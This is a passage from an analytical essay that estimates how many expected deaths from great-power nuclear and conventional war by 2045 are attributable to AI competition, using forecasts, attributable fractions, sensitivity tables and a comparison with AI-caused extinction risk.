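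These figures can't show AI's share of nuclear war deaths either. The AI forecast includes pathogens and AI systems that turn against people, and nobody asked participants how much of it came from war. Participants also disagreed strongly about AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views.

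A similar error can occur within an estimate of the risk of war. Kempkey and colleagues warn that several paths to war may have a common driver, such as the spread of AI capabilities, and that treating the paths separately risks counting that driver's effect more than once. But treating them separately can also make the total too low, because some paths, such as disinformation and shorter decision times, reinforce each other. Estimating the risk of war twice, once with all the effects of AI and once with none, is safer than adding up a separate increase for each path.

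Published forecasts of war usually include AI's effect already, so they give p₁ rather than p₀. An analyst who treated a 10% forecast as the probability without AI and multiplied it by a relative risk of 1.25 would get 12.5% and count part of AI's effect twice.

### If AI makes war less likely

AI could also prevent wars, in which case its share of the deaths would be negative. Kempkey and colleagues write that AI tools for crisis management could limit escalation, and that the effect of an AI arms race depends partly on whether the new weapons favor attack or defense. Hadshar reports that one team in the tournament argued that AI might make a nuclear first strike harder, or have little effect on deterrence either way.

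If AI reduced the chance of war from 10% to 8%, the relative risk would be 0.8 and the attributable fraction −25%. The minus sign means that AI prevents deaths. The prevented deaths equal 25% of the deaths expected with AI, or 20% of those expected without it. Negative fractions can be confusingly large. If AI prevented nine wars out of ten, the fraction would be −900%. It is therefore clearer to report the number of expected deaths that AI prevents.

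AI could also make wars rarer but deadlier. Suppose it cut the chance of war from 10% to 8% but raised the average toll from 50 million to 60 million. The two-term formula then gives

(−2% × 50 million) + (8% × 10 million) = −1 million + 800,000 = −200,000.

AI would reduce expected deaths by 200,000, although any war that did happen would be deadlier. If the average toll of a war rose to 65 million instead, AI would increase expected deaths by 200,000.

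An estimate that ignores the chance that AI lowers the risk of war is biased upward. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI raises the risk by 3 percentage points and a 40% chance that it lowers the risk by 2 points. The expected change is an increase of 1 point, but counting the favorable case as zero gives 1.8 points. AI could cause a war in many ways, which makes an increase in risk more likely than a decrease, but no measurement rules out a decrease.

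### What AI policy could prevent

Even if AI accounts for a large share of the expected deaths, AI policy may be able to prevent only a few of them. The attributable fraction compares the real world with one in which the AI development doesn't happen at all, and few policies could achieve that. In the Samotsvety forecaster's estimates, superintelligence adds 14 percentage points to the risk of war. Cutting the chance of superintelligence within ten years from 40% to 30% would reduce the risk of war from 39% to 35.5%, a drop of 3.5 points, or a quarter of the 14.

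A policy that binds only one country might achieve even less. If the United States slowed its AI work and China did not, the race might become less intense, or China might pull ahead and give Washington a new reason to fear the future. Enforcing a limit by bombing a rival's data centers could start the war that the policy was meant to prevent. If the great powers stopped competing over AI, they might compete harder over something else, such as weapons in space.

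Other measures could also prevent deaths attributable to AI. A reliable line of communication between leaders could stop a false alarm from becoming a war, whether a chatbot or a radar operator made the mistake. In the Taiwan example, settling the dispute over the island would reduce the risk by 8 points, more than the 6 points from ending the AI competition.

Kempkey and colleagues recommend concentrating on five factors that several paths to catastrophe share: the quality of information, the time available for decisions, how threatened the great powers feel, the spread of military capabilities, and the weakening of international norms. AI affects all five, but governments can influence most of them without regulating AI. For example, they could agree to keep ships and aircraft farther apart during a crisis, which would give both sides more time to check a report before acting on it.

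## Expected deaths: the full calculation

With a middle value for every input, competition over AI accounts for about 2.2 million expected deaths from nuclear war between great powers by 2045. Lower values bring the figure down to about 10,000, and higher ones raise it to 40 million.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that nuclear weapons kill over 10 million people by 2045 | 1% | 5% | 5% | Published ("How likely a great-power war is, with and without advanced AI") |
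| Share of that risk from war between great powers | 40% | 40% | 40% | Assumed, guided by published medians (same section) |
| Share attributable to AI | 5% | 20% | 40% | Assumed ("What share of the deaths to attribute to AI") |
| Average deaths if the war happens | 51 million | 551 million | 5 billion | Direct deaths published ("Deaths from blast, fire and fallout"), chance of famine assumed ("How many people would starve") |
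| Expected deaths attributable to AI | 10,000 | 2.2 million | 40 million | The four inputs multiplied |

The 1% and 5% are the median forecasts of superforecasters and experts, and the 51 million is Rodriguez's average for direct deaths in a US–Russia war. Using the corrected average of 36 million would lower the first case to about 7,000. In the survey by Williams and colleagues, wars between Russia and NATO or between the United States and China account for 30% to 40% of the risk. All three cases use the top of that range because a war in Korea, to which experts gave another 20% to 28%, could draw in the great powers.

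The estimates of AI's share have the weakest support. The 5% is a low guess. The 20% matches the reduction in risk that the median expert expected from an agreement on AI in nuclear command, and the 40% is slightly above the 36% implied by one Samotsvety forecaster's numbers.

The middle toll is the 51 million direct deaths plus a 10% chance of a famine that kills 5 billion people. That chance averages out to 500 million famine deaths, not far from the 392 million that an ALLFED contractor calculated for large nuclear wars. Forecasts offer a second check. In 2022, nuclear experts put the annual chance of nuclear weapons killing a tenth of humanity at about 0.12%, half the annual chance that experts in 2024 gave to 10 million deaths. This ratio is rough because the two groups of experts were different. If it holds, half of all nuclear catastrophes kill at least 800 million people and the rest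 kill at least 10 million, so the average toll is at least 405 million.

The 5% forecast dates from 2024, and no nuclear catastrophe has happened in the two and a half years since. If the risk is constant over time, the chance of one in the rest of the period is about 4.4%. The calculation also omits nuclear wars that kill fewer than 10 million people. If such a war between great powers had a 5% chance of happening and killed a million people on average (both invented figures), it would add only 10,000 expected deaths attributable to AI.

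### Conventional war

A war without nuclear weapons is more likely but far less deadly.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the war by 2045 | 8% | 11% | 20% |
| Share attributable to AI | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| Average deaths | 15,000 | 860,000 | 10 million |
| Expected deaths attributable to AI | 60 | 19,000 | 800,000 |

The 8% is the superforecasters' estimate of the chance that American forces fight China or Russia before 2030, so it is low for the whole period. The 11% comes from applying Clare's annual rate over 21 years, and the 20% comes from Metaculus users' forecast of a world war. The lowest toll comes from the three-week war games over Taiwan, the middle one from the invented mix of wars in "Deaths in a war without nuclear weapons," and the highest is the minimum number of deaths Metaculus requires to count a war as a world war. Some of those world wars would be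 nuclear, so the high case partly overlaps with the nuclear calculation.

Conventional war adds 2% or less to the total in every case. It matters to the expected toll mainly because it could lead to a nuclear war.

### Why the mean is far above the median

The middle case gives a 2% chance of a nuclear catastrophe caused by a great-power war. The median number of deaths is therefore zero.

| Outcome by 2045 | Probability | Deaths | Probability × deaths |
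|---|---|---|---|
| No such catastrophe | 98% | 0 | 0 |
| Nuclear war without a global famine | 1.8% | 51 million | 0.9 million |
| Nuclear war with a global famine | 0.2% | 5.05 billion | 10.1 million |

The total is 11 million, of which AI's 20% is 2.2 million. An outcome with a 1-in-500 chance supplies 92% of it.

Uncertainty about the inputs raises the mean further. Suppose the chance of war, AI's share and the average toll are each equally likely to be a third of the middle value, the middle value, or three times it. The median of their product is still 2.2 million, but the mean is about 6.6 million, because tripling a value adds much more than dividing it by three removes. Giving the low, middle and high cases equal weight produces a mean of 14 million, nearly all of it from the high case.

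The 5% also depends on using the median rather than the mean. Experts' forecasts had a standard deviation of 18.4 percentage points. A mean cannot differ from the median by more than one standard deviation, so the experts' mean, already known to exceed 6%, was at most about 23%. Using the mean would raise the middle case to somewhere between 2.7 and 10 million. Williams and colleagues preferred medians partly because a few extreme answers hardly affect them. This makes sense when some participants may have answered carelessly, but using the median also discards the views of anyone who had sound reasons for a high forecast.

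### When the inputs rise together

Multiplying averages gives the right answer only if the inputs are uncorrelated. For two inputs X and Y,

average of XY = average of X × average of Y + covariance of X and Y.

The covariance is positive when high values of X tend to accompany high values of Y. An intense AI race could raise several inputs at once. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to encourage governments to automate nuclear decisions, which might appeal most to a weaker state that is losing ground. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. Such automation could make war more likely and also harder to stop before it reached cities.

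The next table imagines two equally likely futures. Its numbers are invented, but their averages are almost exactly those of the middle case.

| | Mild rivalry | Intense race | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear catastrophe by 2045 | 1% | 9% | 5% |
| Share attributable to AI | 5% | 35% | 20% |
| Average deaths | 50 million | 1.05 billion | 550 million |
| Expected deaths attributable to AI | 10,000 | 13.2 million | 6.6 million |

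Multiplying the averages in the last column, with the same 40% for great powers, gives 2.2 million expected deaths, a third of the correct figure. Part of the error comes from averaging the toll over futures instead of over wars. Nine out of ten wars in this example happen in the intense race, so the average war kills 950 million people, not 550 million.

Correlation can also lower the total. The AI competition is mainly between the United States and China, and China has far fewer warheads than Russia. Suppose a Russia–NATO nuclear war is twice as likely as a US–China one, and AI accounts for 10% of the risk of the first but 40% of the risk of the second. AI's average share of the risk is still 20%. If the US–China war would kill 100 million people on average and the Russia–NATO war about 776 million, the overall average is still 551 million, but expected deaths attributable to AI fall from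 2.2 million to 1.3 million.

It is hard to say which effect is stronger. Accounting for the first would require separate estimates for a world with an intense AI race and a world without one, which forecasters have not supplied. A separate calculation for each pair of countries would account for the second.

### Which inputs matter most

Each row below changes one input and leaves the others at their middle values.

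| Input | Low value | Expected deaths | High value | Expected deaths | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famine | None | 200,000 | 5 billion deaths in total | 20 million | 98 |
| Share attributable to AI | 5% | 550,000 | 40% | 4.4 million | 8 |
| Chance of nuclear catastrophe | 1% | 440,000 | 5% | 2.2 million | 5 |
| Share from great-power war | 30% | 1.7 million | 60% | 3.3 million | 2 |
| Direct deaths | 10 million | 2.0 million | 360 million | 3.4 million | 1.7 |

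Famine affects the expected death toll far more than any other input. Its range reflects disagreement over how well cities would burn and whether countries would keep trading food, neither of which has much to do with AI. Researchers have studied direct deaths more closely than most of the other inputs, but these deaths barely affect the result unless there is no famine.

The order of the next two rows depends on the ranges chosen. If the chance of a catastrophe is varied over the middle half of the experts' forecasts, from 1% to 18.5%, it would matter more than AI's share. But AI's share is the only input that could be negative, which would make the total negative too.

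An input with a modest effect on the estimate can still be the best one for governments to work on. The median expert thought six policies together, including a crisis communications network, would halve the chance of a nuclear catastrophe. In the middle case, that would prevent 5.5 million expected deaths from great-power war, 1.1 million of them attributable to AI.

### Published calculations that count present lives

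The closest published calculation is in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* (Shulman and Thornley, 2024), which makes the case for prevention without relying on the value of future generations. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. From the philosopher Toby Ord they take chances over the next century of 10% for an AI disaster, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If these are independent, the chance of at least one is

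1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) = 17%,

or about 1.85% per decade. At least five in nine people would die, so an American alive today has about a 1% chance of dying this way in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley calculate that cutting the decade's risk by 0.1 percentage points would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, saving them is worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for ten years. They expect the measures they recommend to cost less than $400 billion.

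Shulman and Thornley's calculation does not separate out wars caused by AI, but its nuclear part can serve as a check. A 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war over a century is about 1.1% over 21 years, which at 5 billion deaths gives 54 million expected deaths. The middle case gives only 11 million for great-power war before the adjustment for AI, although it assumes a higher probability. The difference comes from Shulman and Thornley's assumption that every full-scale nuclear war kills at least 5 billion people, which they base on Rodriguez's famine estimate and the work of Xia and colleagues. Xia and colleagues reach 5 billion only with 150 Tg of soot. Shulman personally expects fewer warheads and a less severe famine, though still billions of deaths on average. If AI accounted for 20% of the 54 million, its share would be 11 million, which is better read as a pessimistic estimate than as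 a central one.

Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that their three risks may be correlated but expect this to make little difference to the total. They are probably right, because correlation affects the combined chance of at least one catastrophe less than it affects a product of probability, share and death toll.

The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health published a larger assessment in October 2026. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) reports that the Commission singled out two of its 17 threats for their "extinction potential": nuclear war followed by famine, and malicious use of AI, including to make biological weapons. It listed conventional war separately. The Commission measured most threats in years of healthy life lost, which do not convert directly into deaths. It also calculated each threat individually, so its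 totals overlap.

The Commission gave no expected toll for nuclear war, only a range from no deaths to fewer than 5,000 survivors (Cribb, 2026, *Human extinction 'now possible' doctors warn*). That range is too wide to replace any input in the calculation. The Commission also counted 21 nuclear close calls between 1948 and 2010, or about one every three years. At that rate, there would be seven more in 21 years. If all the danger came from such incidents, the experts' 5% would mean each had about a 0.7% chance of ending in catastrophe.

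Cribb also reports a forecast of 81 million deaths from conventional wars by 2100, mostly in Africa. That is about 23 million over 21 years, compared with roughly 95,000 expected deaths in the middle case from conventional great-power wars, whatever their cause. Wars without fighting between great powers are likely to continue to kill far more people than great-power wars, unless a great-power war turns nuclear.

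### Comparison with AI-caused extinction

About 8.3 billion people are alive today, so each percentage point of extinction risk means 83 million expected deaths. The table compares several possible extinction risks with the three nuclear cases, counting only people alive now.

| Chance of AI-caused extinction by 2045 | Expected deaths from extinction | War's share of the total, low case | Middle case | High case |
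|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 83,000 | 11% | 96% | over 99% |
| 0.01% | 830,000 | 1% | 73% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 8.3 million | 0.1% | 21% | 83% |
| 1% | 83 million | 0.01% | 3% | 33% |
| 10% | 830 million | under 0.01% | 0.3% | 5% |

War and extinction contribute equally to expected deaths when the chance of extinction is about 1 in 3,800 in the middle case, or about 1 in 200 in the high case. For anyone who puts the chance of extinction at 10%, war deaths are negligible by comparison unless they also accept the high case. For someone who thinks extinction is nearly impossible, war could account for most of the expected deaths from the two risks.

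Published forecasts cover most of the lower half of the table. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the Lancet Commission used figures from the 2022 forecasting tournament, in which superforecasters gave AI-caused extinction a 0.4% chance by 2100 and AI experts gave it 3%. If the risk is spread evenly over the years to 2100, those figures come to about 0.1% and 0.8% over 21 years. Anderson's 3% fits the tournament better than the 10% Cribb gives as the AI experts' collective figure, because the tournament's AI experts gave only a 12% chance to the much broader event of AI killing a tenth of humanity.

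Some people at AI companies are far more worried. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance in 2025 of things going "really, really badly." That need not mean extinction, so his estimate does not belong in the table.

Combining one group's low forecast of extinction with another group's high forecast of war would exaggerate the importance of war. With the superforecasters' numbers for both, and middle values for AI's share and the average toll, war causes about 440,000 expected deaths and extinction about 9 million, so war is 5% of the total. With the specialists' numbers for both, war is 3%. The two groups disagree about the size of each risk, but their numbers give nearly the same proportion. If nuclear war always killed 5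 billion people and AI's share were 40%, war's part would rise to 47% on the superforecasters' numbers and 37% on the specialists'.

These comparisons treat war and extinction as separate risks, but Rendall and colleagues argue that the same race increases both, since governments in a hurry may neglect safety as well as frighten their rivals. The expected deaths from each can still be added, with a small correction for cases where both happen. An agreement that slowed the race could reduce both risks, so even someone who considers war deaths negligible by comparison has reason to support some of the same policies as someone who worries mainly about war.
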